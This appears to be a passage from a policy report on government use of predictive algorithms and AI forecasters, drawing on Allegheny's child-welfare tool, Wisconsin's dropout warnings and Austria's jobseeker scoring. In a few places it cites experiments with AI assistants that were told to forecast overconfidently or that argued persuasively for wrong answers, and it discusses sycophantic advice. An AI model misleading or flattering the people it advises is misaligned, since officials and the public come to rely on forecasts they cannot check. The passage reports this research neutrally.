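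This is strong evidence that accuracy tests can miss value choices, but weaker evidence that removing the disputed data would make the tool much fairer. In reports involving at least five people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others. Leaving out the "ever" records reduced that gap only slightly, from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

### The county's response

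The ACLU asked the county for comments twice before publishing its critique and received none. The county's spokesman later declined to answer detailed questions about the critique, ABC 17 News reported. The county had already defended some of the same data when federal civil-rights lawyers investigated possible discrimination against people with disabilities. It said that the disability data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents may need extra support, according to WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). It added that it had sometimes removed such data and that staff could always override the tool. Predictive power is a weak reason to keep data if removing it barely affects the model's accuracy, as is the case here.

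The county's better argument is that the tool improved on earlier screening. The county had commissioned an ethics review, and its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) agreed with the reviewers that, given the tool's greater accuracy, there would be "significant ethical issues in not using" it. Before 2016, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones, although these figures presumably rely on the tool's own measure of risk.

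Racial gaps also narrowed. In one study that the county cites, the gap between Black and white children in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Two of the study's three authors had developed the tool. The department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) reports that evaluators from Stanford University found a smaller improvement. The overall gap in investigations fell by about a third, but the change was not statistically significant. The evaluators compared 2015 and 2016 with a period that included the start of the Covid pandemic, so the tool may not have caused all of the change.

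The county and its critics can both be right. The county compares the tool with staff working without it, while the audit compares it with other possible designs. The tool could be fairer than the old system but less fair than a version that doesn't use juvenile probation records.

The county says it consulted the community while developing the tool. But when researchers held discussions with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, the responses were mostly negative. In its 2024 summary, the department says their concerns "did not appear justified". It may be right about the fear that the tool widens racial gaps. But some participants also said the money would do more good if the county gave it to families, and a study of the tool's accuracy could not show that they were wrong to want this.

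In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that agencies tend to record public input in forms they can process, such as attendance counts and coded comments, which cannot easily capture a demand not to use a system at all. They studied 22 documents about Allegheny's tool and police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland. These documents cannot show how seriously officials took an objection in private.

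### A checklist for hidden value judgements

A council that sets its weights openly gains less from doing so if a supplier makes other value choices in private. Before relying on a forecaster, it should find out who made each of these choices:

| Question | In Allegheny |
|---|---|
| Who chose the outcome? | The county and its developers chose removal from home, not injury or a family's need for help |
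| Who chose the groups? | The tool combines all the children in a report into one case |
| Who chose the baseline? | The county uses its old system, while the audit uses other possible designs |
| Who decided how bad each error is? | The county set the cut-offs for its default decisions |

A cut-off can reveal how its designers weigh one kind of error against another. Even among children with the highest score, officials remove fewer than half from their homes. The county investigates these families by default, accepting many investigations that will not end in a removal in order to miss fewer children in danger. Many residents might agree with that choice, but they should know that someone made it.

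The council should also ask how the supplier measures unfairness between groups. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows that different measures can lead to different conclusions when money is short. Suppose a housing programme helps 40 per cent of applicants in one group and 20 per cent in another, and budget cuts reduce these figures to 10 and 2 per cent. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 8, but members of the first group are now five times as likely as members of the second to get help, up from twice as likely. The agency could truthfully report either a fall or a rise in inequality.

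The council can test an AI for political leanings by changing only the political framing of a question. It might ask many times how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, sometimes naming a conservative minister as the sponsor and sometimes a socialist one. If the average answers are 10,000 and 4,000, while averages from repeated batches with identical wording differ by only about 1,000, the sponsor's name is affecting the forecast. The question should state that the law has passed and will stay in force, because otherwise the name could be a reasonable clue to how long the policy will last.

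A model that always overestimates what government can achieve, whoever proposes the policy, would pass this test. Testing its forecasts against the results of finished pilots could reveal the bias, provided that some results disappointed supporters of intervention and others disappointed supporters of markets.

Finally, the council should put the same questions to forecasters built in different ways. Agreement between several language models is not very reassuring, since 17 of the 20 that Lee and colleagues tested leaned in the same direction. A conventional economic model, or two economists with opposing politics, would be a better comparison. When the forecasters disagree, the council can ask them to swap definitions and data one at a time. If two forecasts about a child-welfare policy differ widely but match once both predict injuries instead of removals, the difference came from which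 outcome each forecaster counted, not from what they expected the policy to do. The council should decide which outcome matters.

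## What government agencies have learned from predictive algorithms

Allegheny County's screening tool is one of many government algorithms that predict what will happen to a particular person. Others predict which pupils will leave school early or which jobseekers will still be out of work in a year. Some agencies have used such algorithms for a decade, long enough for researchers to ask whether accurate predictions led to better results.

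### Who is at risk and who would benefit

An agency with a limited number of places on a programme needs to know whose future the programme would change. Most of these algorithms predict something else, namely who will do badly. Suppose a job centre has 100 places on a training course and two groups of 100 jobseekers:

| Group | Unemployed after a year without the course | Unemployed after a year with the course |
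|---|---|---|
| Long out of work | 80 | 75 |
| Recently laid off | 40 | 25 |

Allocating places by a perfectly accurate risk score would give them all to the first group, and 5 fewer people would be unemployed a year later. Giving the places to the second group would reduce unemployment by 15. The score depends only on the first column of figures, while the causal effect of the course is the difference between the two columns. An agency can build a risk score from its old records, but it ideally needs a randomised trial to estimate the effect.

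The job centre might still choose the first group because it thinks people with the worst prospects have the strongest claim to help, which would be a reasonable value choice. But it would be a mistake to choose them on the assumption that people at high risk will benefit a lot from the help.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil and school, such as test scores, race and family income, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It also labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk. About 11 per cent received the high-risk label, and the department advised schools to attend to these pupils first.

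*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions of on-time graduation with the outcomes of about 215,000 pupils who had received scores in eighth grade, at around age 13. The predictions were good. Nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, against 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group.

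The ranking was less fair than these totals suggest. The system underestimated almost every pupil's chance of graduating, but it underestimated White pupils' chances by more. Among pupils whose real chance was 80 per cent, White pupils had scores of around 35 per cent and other pupils had scores closer to 60 per cent. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have helped White pupils before others who were equally at risk.

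To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares pupils just either side of the cut-off between labels. The cut-off was in effect 75.5 per cent, with pupils scoring just below it labelled high risk and those just above it labelled moderate risk. As with the cut-off for Optimism's grants, a jump in graduation rates at that point should come from the label.

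Among 1,888 pupils within one percentage point of the cut-off, the high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12, so the study could neither confirm a benefit nor rule out a large one. Five points is roughly the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The method also provides little evidence about pupils far below the cut-off, whose teachers may already have been worried about them.

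### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state had needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about the pupils and another only on facts about their schools and districts, such as budgets, average test scores and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils. Among the 11 per cent of pupils rated most at risk, 61 per cent graduated on time when the full model did the rating, compared with 68 per cent when the school-level model did.

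The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but using it might not produce more graduates. Suppose extra tutoring raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, whether that chance starts at 61 per cent or 68. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so tutoring the riskiest 11 per cent would produce about 360 more graduates under either model.

School-level facts predicted graduation so well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Within the same school, a pupil's own test scores, race and sex were only weakly related to graduation. Five of the state's roughly 500 high schools accounted for 10 per cent of all dropouts. Targeting schools instead of individual pupils also allows help that nobody can give to a single pupil, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was "a much more actionable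 way of improving graduation outcomes".

The argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which the study did not test. It also gives every extra graduate equal weight. A state that cared most about the pupils least likely to graduate would have a reason to keep individual scores, because a school-level model does not identify struggling pupils in successful schools. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their findings to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

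### Better predictions or more staff

When results are disappointing, agencies often try to make their predictions more accurate. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares this with paying for more staff. It uses the records of 274,515 German jobseekers to predict how long each would stay unemployed. About 15 per cent of the spells lasted more than a year, which Germany counts as long-term unemployment.

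One model explained 15 per cent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. An employment office that used it to pick 10 per cent of jobseekers for an interview would reach 28 per cent of those heading for long-term unemployment. Interviewing 25 per cent would reach 56 per cent, and reaching three-quarters would mean interviewing about 40 per cent of all jobseekers.

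The general comparison comes from a mathematical model in which both the outcomes and the prediction errors follow bell curves. The share of the worst-off people that an agency finds is

*V* = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √*R*²) ÷ β

Here α is the share of the population the agency can screen, β is the share it counts as worst-off, and *R*² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a cut-off point on a standard bell curve. Φ₂ is the chance that a person is below both cut-offs, the one for predictions and the one for real outcomes. If the agency wants to find the worst-off 20 per cent, the formula gives these results:

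| | Population screened | Variation explained | Worst-off people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| More staff | 40% | 25% | 69% |
| Better predictions | 20% | 45% | 54% |

The agency would find more than twice as many extra people by hiring staff to add 20 points of capacity as by improving its model to explain 20 more points of variation. It should therefore prefer the staff unless they cost more than about twice as much as the better model.

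Improving predictions helps more than expanding screening capacity in two situations. If the existing predictions are close to useless, even a crude model can greatly improve on choosing at random, provided the agency has enough staff to act on it. If the predictions are already nearly perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as it wants to find, only a few errors remain to fix. Most agencies are somewhere in between. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that when predictions explain between 15 and 85 per cent of the variation, and the agency can screen no more people than it is looking for, a small increase in capacity usually helps at least as much as an equal increase in explained variation.

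AI could change the answer by making better predictions much cheaper, but it can't supply facts that the records leave out. Even with detailed employment histories, the German model reached at most 15 per cent. Its extra complexity added little, since a decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 per cent fewer high-risk people.

The calculation counts how many people who need help are found, but doesn't measure whether the office can help them. It also treats picking someone who turns out not to need help as harmless. That is reasonable for an interview with a job adviser, but would not be for an investigation into child neglect.

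### When the budget shrinks

An agency's capacity also affects how a ranking treats different groups. Moon and Guha compare two ways of using a risk score. One is strict ranking, where everybody in the highest category gets help before anybody in the next. The other gives each category a fixed share of the places, as some public housing schemes and vaccine programmes do.

Suppose 100 people from the north of a city and 100 from the south apply for housing support. The score puts 40 northerners and 10 southerners in the high-risk category. The fixed-share rule gives that category 40 per cent of the places and everyone else 60 per cent.

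| Places available | Rule | Northerners helped | Southerners helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Either rule | 70% | 55% |
| 50 | Strict ranking | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | Fixed shares | 28% | 22% |

With 125 places, the two rules give the same result, so the council might not care which it adopts. After the cut, northerners are four times as likely as southerners to get help under strict ranking, although the algorithm is the same. Moon and Guha prove that this ratio can grow without limit as places become scarce. But fixed shares leave 30 high-risk people without help while 30 lower-risk people receive it. The council should choose between the rules with the smaller budget in mind.

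This is a result about a simplified model, so it does not show how large such gaps are in real programmes.

### Austria's three groups of jobseekers

In 2016, Austria's public employment service (AMS) began developing a score that it planned to use to decide what help jobseekers could get. A statistical model estimated each person's chance of working a certain number of days within a set period, and the score placed them in a group with high, medium or low chances. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), a judgment by the country's highest administrative court, lists the model's inputs, which included age, sex, nationality group, education, health problems and caring responsibilities, but not motivation, debts or housing.

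The groups were named for people's predicted chances of finding work, but they also determined what support people would get. Those with medium chances were to receive the most support. People with low chances could still use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not the expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. A forecast that someone has a poor chance of finding work does not imply that she should get less training, and another country could use the same score to give her more.

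The AMS made its choice because it expected costly programmes to achieve more for people in the middle. This is a claim about causal effects, like the one in the invented job centre, and the score did not test it. *The Suitability of AMS Profiling as an Instrument for a More Effective Use of Labour Market Policy Measures*, an evaluation of the plan, concluded from existing studies that the change would probably not bring the gains the AMS hoped for. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) later found that employment programmes helped people with low chances more than people with medium chances, and that training programmes were not consistently less effective for the low group. The plan would therefore have moved money away from the worst-off without the efficiency that was supposed to justify it. If people in the low group had then stayed unemployed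 for lack of training, their records would have made the score look accurate.

In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021, when its use was due to become compulsory, unless the AMS could point to a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that the law did not clearly allow such profiling. It also feared that busy advisers would adopt the score unquestioningly, which would make the decision automatic in practice. European law restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing.

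The courts took five years to settle the matter:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | The Federal Administrative Court overturns the ban |
| December 2023 | The highest administrative court sets that ruling aside, which sends the case back |
| September 2025 | The Federal Administrative Court again rules for the AMS |

In between, the European Court of Justice had ruled in a case about credit scores that a score can count as an automated decision if it plays a decisive role in what follows. The Austrian court found that the AMS score would not play such a role, because advisers had to interview each jobseeker first, were trained in what the score left out, and could correct it. The software could not reverse their corrections, and managers could step in if an adviser accepted every score. These safeguards were sensible, but the compulsory national system had never started, so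 the court was mostly judging how the AMS intended it to work.

Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) noted after the ruling that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal, but the system will not return either way. In autumn 2020, the AMS had to delete the data and nearly all the development work, worth about €2.5 million. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, AMS head Johannes Kopf said the agency would not revive the project and that today "one would probably use AI". A newer model might estimate people's chances more accurately, but the AMS would still need evidence about whom the training helps.

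### Where the benefit was lost

A warning about a pupil can help only if somebody reads it, and about a third of Wisconsin school districts did not regularly log in to see their scores. But Perdomo and colleagues measured the effect only in districts that did log in, so the unread scores do not explain the uncertain result.

Schools received no prescriptive guidance on how to act on a score, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports, and nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. If the warnings failed, researchers can't tell whether high-risk pupils got no extra help or got help that didn't work. The first problem calls for more counsellors, while the second calls for a different programme. A simple log of who saw each warning and what they offered the pupil would have let researchers tell the two problems apart.

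Trials of similar systems elsewhere suggest that both steps are difficult. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that randomly chose about half of 73 schools in the American Midwest to adopt a warning system. After a year, slightly fewer pupils at those schools were chronically absent, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low grades. The schools had struggled to get the system working, so a year may have been too short. A two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions.

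In Austria, the weak step was deciding who should get which help. The public employment service (AMS) had training to offer and detailed rules for its advisers, but it planned to withhold the most expensive courses from one group because of an assumption about who would benefit, which later evidence did not support. It could have tested that assumption before building the system. If a course has 100 places and 300 suitable applicants from all three groups, the service can draw lots for the places and see who gains most.

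### Using AI to review laws

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a plan for an AI system that would link the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects, and suggest amendments.

Tracking a law's effects is harder than ranking pupils. Wisconsin could compare thousands of similar pupils on either side of a cut-off, but a national law usually applies to everyone from the same day. If a new law makes it easier to start a company and registrations then rise, a growing economy may explain most of the increase. A system that attributed the whole increase to the law might recommend more laws of the same kind. Introducing some laws in one emirate before the others would allow a better comparison.

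The choice of which effects to track matters too. A system that counted company registrations but not unpaid wages could suggest amendments that help founders at the expense of their employees.

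## Presenting forecasts, making the decision and checking it afterwards

Wisconsin had good predictions but no record of what schools did with them. Before asking for any forecasts, a government should therefore settle how it will present them, who will make the decision and how it will check the results afterwards.

### Before anyone forecasts

The government should publish its questions and its goal measure before it sees any answers. Otherwise officials can choose the question whose answer suits their policy. A forecast costs $8 and takes five minutes, so an adviser could ask an AI forty versions of a question about a crime bill, varying the wording, outcome and date, and release only the most favorable answer. A public log of every question would make this harder, although an adviser could still test the questions privately first.

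In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that the official record should name who commissioned a policy simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it. Without such a record, they argue, the developer, the ministry and the minister can all blame one another for a harmful policy, and people who want to challenge it in court may have no identifiable decision to challenge. They also argue that the body that commissioned the simulation should not control its validation, and that the people affected should be involved while officials are still writing the questions. If people see only the finished results, they can object that officials left out an outcome, but the forecasts will already have been made without it.

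### Forecasters that make different mistakes

The government should put its questions to several forecasters, but asking three different AI models may be little better than asking one. Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 past events in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

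If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the spread of the errors by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With three forecasters, averaging reduces the spread by only 8 per cent if the correlation is 0.77, but by 32 per cent if it is 0.2.

Some of the correlation was inevitable, since three forecasters who give a coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads will all miss by the same amount. But the combined forecast of people on Metaculus, where the questions came from, had a Brier score of 0.084, while the best of the three models scored 0.161 (lower is better). The models therefore shared some mistakes that the combined human forecast avoided. These models are old, and newer ones may differ more from one another.

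Forecasters should also submit their forecasts separately and be held accountable for their own accuracy. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows that an adviser who expects her client to consult a chatbot too may do best by exaggerating in the opposite direction to the chatbot's error. Suppose she expects rents to rise by 4 per cent and knows that the minister's chatbot will predict 8 per cent. If he averages the two figures, she can bring him to 4 per cent by forecasting zero. But if he forgets to ask the chatbot, he will plan for no rise.

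### Showing the results without adding them up

The published forecast should show each outcome with its range. Suppose a health board can either pay for nurses to visit patients at home or open a walk-in clinic, and each range below has an 80 per cent chance of containing the true result.

| Policy | Emergency hospital admissions prevented each year | Hours of waiting saved each year |
|---|---|---|
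| Home visits | 300 (250 to 350) | 10,000 (8,000 to 12,000) |
| Walk-in clinic | 200 (−100 to 500) | 40,000 (30,000 to 50,000) |

A reader who thinks preventing one admission is worth as much as saving 200 hours of waiting would score the clinic at 80,000 and home visits at 70,000. At 400 hours, home visits score higher, at 130,000 to the clinic's 120,000. The board could put the table online with a slider so readers can apply their own weights.

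If the board had published only the totals at 200 hours, it would have chosen the weight for everyone and hidden the chance that the clinic sends more people to hospital, perhaps because its doctors find problems that patients would have ignored. At the bottom of the forecast range, the clinic's total falls to 20,000. How much risk to accept is also a value choice, and a cautious reader might choose home visits because of that low total, even if she puts an admission at 200 hours.

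A fluent explanation beside the numbers may make an AI's errors harder to catch. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw an AI's written explanation recovered from 16.2 per cent of its wrong predictions, while people who saw its probability recovered from 37.5 per cent. The probability group also agreed with fewer of the AI's correct predictions (75.8 per cent against 84.2 per cent), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence for leaving explanations out, but it is a good reason to present the probability first.

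### How people use AI forecasts

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on forecasting with an AI assistant. In it, 991 people forecast six figures for the end of 2023, such as the number of commercial flights. Some had an assistant told to forecast well, and others had one told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The comparison group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

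People's errors were 24 per cent smaller with the good assistant than in the comparison group, and 28 per cent smaller with the poor one. The poor assistant did better because of one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many people seem to have confused with the price of a bitcoin. The poor assistant encouraged much higher guesses, which happened to be closer to the right answer. The table leaves that question out, as Schoenegger and colleagues did in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

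| Assistant | Average person's error | Error of the group's middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Told to forecast well | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Told to forecast badly | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |

People with the poor assistant can't simply have copied it, because when the researchers asked it directly how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea that December, its answer was 471 per cent too high. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing the numbers made people think harder. It may also be that most people have no idea how many flights operate in a day, so even a bad starting figure rules out the wildest guesses. No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much either assistant would improve on unaided judgement.

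The last column matters more to a government that combines its officials' forecasts. The poor assistant made the average person more accurate but the group's middle forecast less accurate. Suppose the right answer is 110, and three people guess 40, 100 and 250. Their average error is 73, but the middle guess misses by only 10. If an assistant moves their guesses to 150, 160 and 170, the average error falls to 50, but the middle guess now misses by 50. A department's combined forecast could therefore get worse even if every official found the assistant useful, so officials should write down their own estimates before they see the AI's.

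How people work with the AI may also matter. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) scored 77 people on live Polymarket questions. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better and always answering 50 per cent would score 25.

| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
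| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The AI models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| The market price | – | 3.5 |

The people who used AI to confirm a guess did worse than if they had answered 50 per cent every time. This was apparently because they looked for agreement, so the result probably doesn't count against writing down an estimate first. Ming calls the study a pilot, and sorted people into these groups only after watching how they worked. The two most striking results come from nine people each. Polymarket's prices are public, so some of the people who investigated most thoroughly may have found them.

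Neither experiment tested whether people learn when to stop trusting a bad adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of science, logic and probability questions with an AI that argued for a chosen answer. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time. Officials who use policy forecasts mostly work without such feedback, because the results arrive years later or never.

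Flattery looks like a smaller danger. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, though less so when the AI was more flattering.

Advice may also have no effect on people's decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a study in which 572 people decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to another person's, but neither changed their decisions. Giving to charity depends largely on values, so this result is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants AI to inform people's beliefs without changing their values.

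Nearly all these participants were students or members of the public, and officials may trust AI less. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes an experiment in which 70 national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 laypeople did, and heavily discounted advice of any kind. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a registered trial that will give about 30 Sri Lankan officials an AI tool for searching policy evidence and compare them with 30 others. The trial runs until 2028 and can detect only large effects.

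These studies don't support a general rule of deferring to AI or of overruling it. People can benefit from an AI even when they reject its numbers, but they can also keep believing an AI that is always wrong. How much officials defer should depend on the forecaster's record on similar questions, so someone has to keep that record.

### Recording the decision and checking it

When officials depart from a forecast, they should write down whether they dispute the forecast or the weights. Suppose the health board opens the clinic although its forecasters expect home visits to prevent more admissions. If the board thinks the forecasters have overlooked a hospital closure and that the clinic will prevent 350 admissions, not 200, it should record the 350 so that an auditor can later score the board as well as the forecasters. Or the board may accept the forecasts but value preventing an admission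 at only 150 hours of waiting. No result can show that this figure is wrong, but voters can object to it and ask why the board used 400 hours the year before.

If a board doesn't record the reasons for its decision, it can later present any disappointing result as a risk it knowingly took. Recording them may also make people think harder. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which having to answer to others reduced *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a tool's advice despite evidence that it is wrong.

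The auditor can then score the forecasts for the policy the board adopted. Officials should see these scores even if the AI passed its tests before adoption, because the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that officials may otherwise keep trusting a forecaster that is usually wrong.

To check an estimate of a policy's effect, a government needs a comparison group, which it can create by phasing the policy in. Suppose the board chooses home visits and draws lots so that ten of its twenty districts start a year before the others. Over that year, admissions fall by 8 per cent in the first ten districts and by 5 per cent in the rest. The visits probably account for about 3 percentage points of the larger fall. If every district had started at once, the board would have seen admissions fall by 8 per cent and might have credited the visits with the whole fall.

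With only ten districts on each side, chance could explain part of the gap. The comparison also ends once the other districts start, so it misses any benefit that takes longer than a year to appear. This method can't be used for policies that must apply to the whole country at once, such as a central bank's interest rate.

### Whether forecasts should bind

A government could follow all these steps and still ignore every forecast. Full futarchy prevents this by letting market prices decide, and its supporters see that as discipline. A construction company that wants a road can now lobby the minister. If a fixed rule decided, the company would have to change the goal measure in public or move the forecast, and Hanson expects better-informed traders to make moving the forecast expensive. (A proposer whose contract is worth more than the trading losses could still come out ahead.)

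Research on human oversight gives this side some support. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that people are usually wrong about when to depart from an algorithm's advice, and that American judges who do so typically make things worse. But judges make thousands of similar decisions with a fairly settled aim, while a legislature that rejects a forecast about a pension reform may care about something the goal measure left out.

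Binding forecasts also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Voters can remove a minister who ignored good advice, but if a rule turned bad advice into law, the minister would blame the forecaster, whom voters can't remove.

Power would also move to whoever chooses which options are compared. If a ministry asks only whether to build a motorway or do nothing, the motorway may win even though a railway would have beaten both. Futarchy partly addresses this by letting anyone propose a policy, but Hanson's illustrative fee of $100,000 would stop most people from doing so unless they found a backer.

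The danger with an AI forecaster is that it could come to serve its owner's interests. Tech Policy Press' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* describes giving several models the same policy document and checklist. ChatGPT and Claude picked out the document's cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control document. Answers can change with the wording of a prompt, so this doesn't prove that any model has a fixed outlook. But if forecasts were binding, switching suppliers could change the law. Governments are also poorly placed to check the models they buy. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, writes that public bodies buying AI for public consultations routinely waive their audit rights or use them badly.

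The worry with a market is that richer traders have more influence on the forecast. In a simple model, the price is an average of traders' beliefs weighted by how much they can stake. If people with 90 per cent of the money expect a policy to bring welfare to 0.62 and everyone else expects 0.52, the price will be 0.61. Hanson's answer, that rich people who bet badly lose their money, works best when bets pay out soon and often. It is less convincing when bets on national welfare take twenty years to settle, because rich traders could be wrong for most of that time before losing any money. People who rely on a benefits office may also know the most about how a reform would work there and have the least to stake.

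The public may also lose the habit of judging for itself. Luo and colleagues argue that a simulation can turn a question about what a society owes its citizens into a technical one, which legislators then leave to the modellers because they can't challenge the model. Regularly seeing advice can have a similar effect on individuals. In the experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who always saw an algorithm's advice began to imitate its past predictions before they saw the next one. Advisory forecasts can also be misused, and Revel and Pénigaud warn against using AI tools to justify political outcomes after the fact.

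For now, the case against binding forecasts is stronger, mainly because nobody has measured how well any forecaster predicts the effects of large reforms. A law could still require a minister who departs from the forecast to publish the reasons within, say, thirty days. This would keep some of the discipline of a binding forecast and let voters know whom to blame.

### What the public will accept

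The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against handing control of society to AI, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to it.

Few members of the public seem to want to hand such decisions to AI. In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, which consults people around the world about AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. Only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, while 49.7 per cent wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. Even when asked to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans, 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

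Accuracy is evidently not the main objection, since 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives do. The objection also extends to human decision-makers. Only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to make community decisions for them, which is a problem for representative government too.

CIP says the survey is not a representative opinion poll. It recruited people online, and 67 per cent were under 35. Opinions may also change as people learn more. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,500 workers. Working under an "AI boss" barely changed their views about AI in government decisions, but factual information about the technology changed them significantly.
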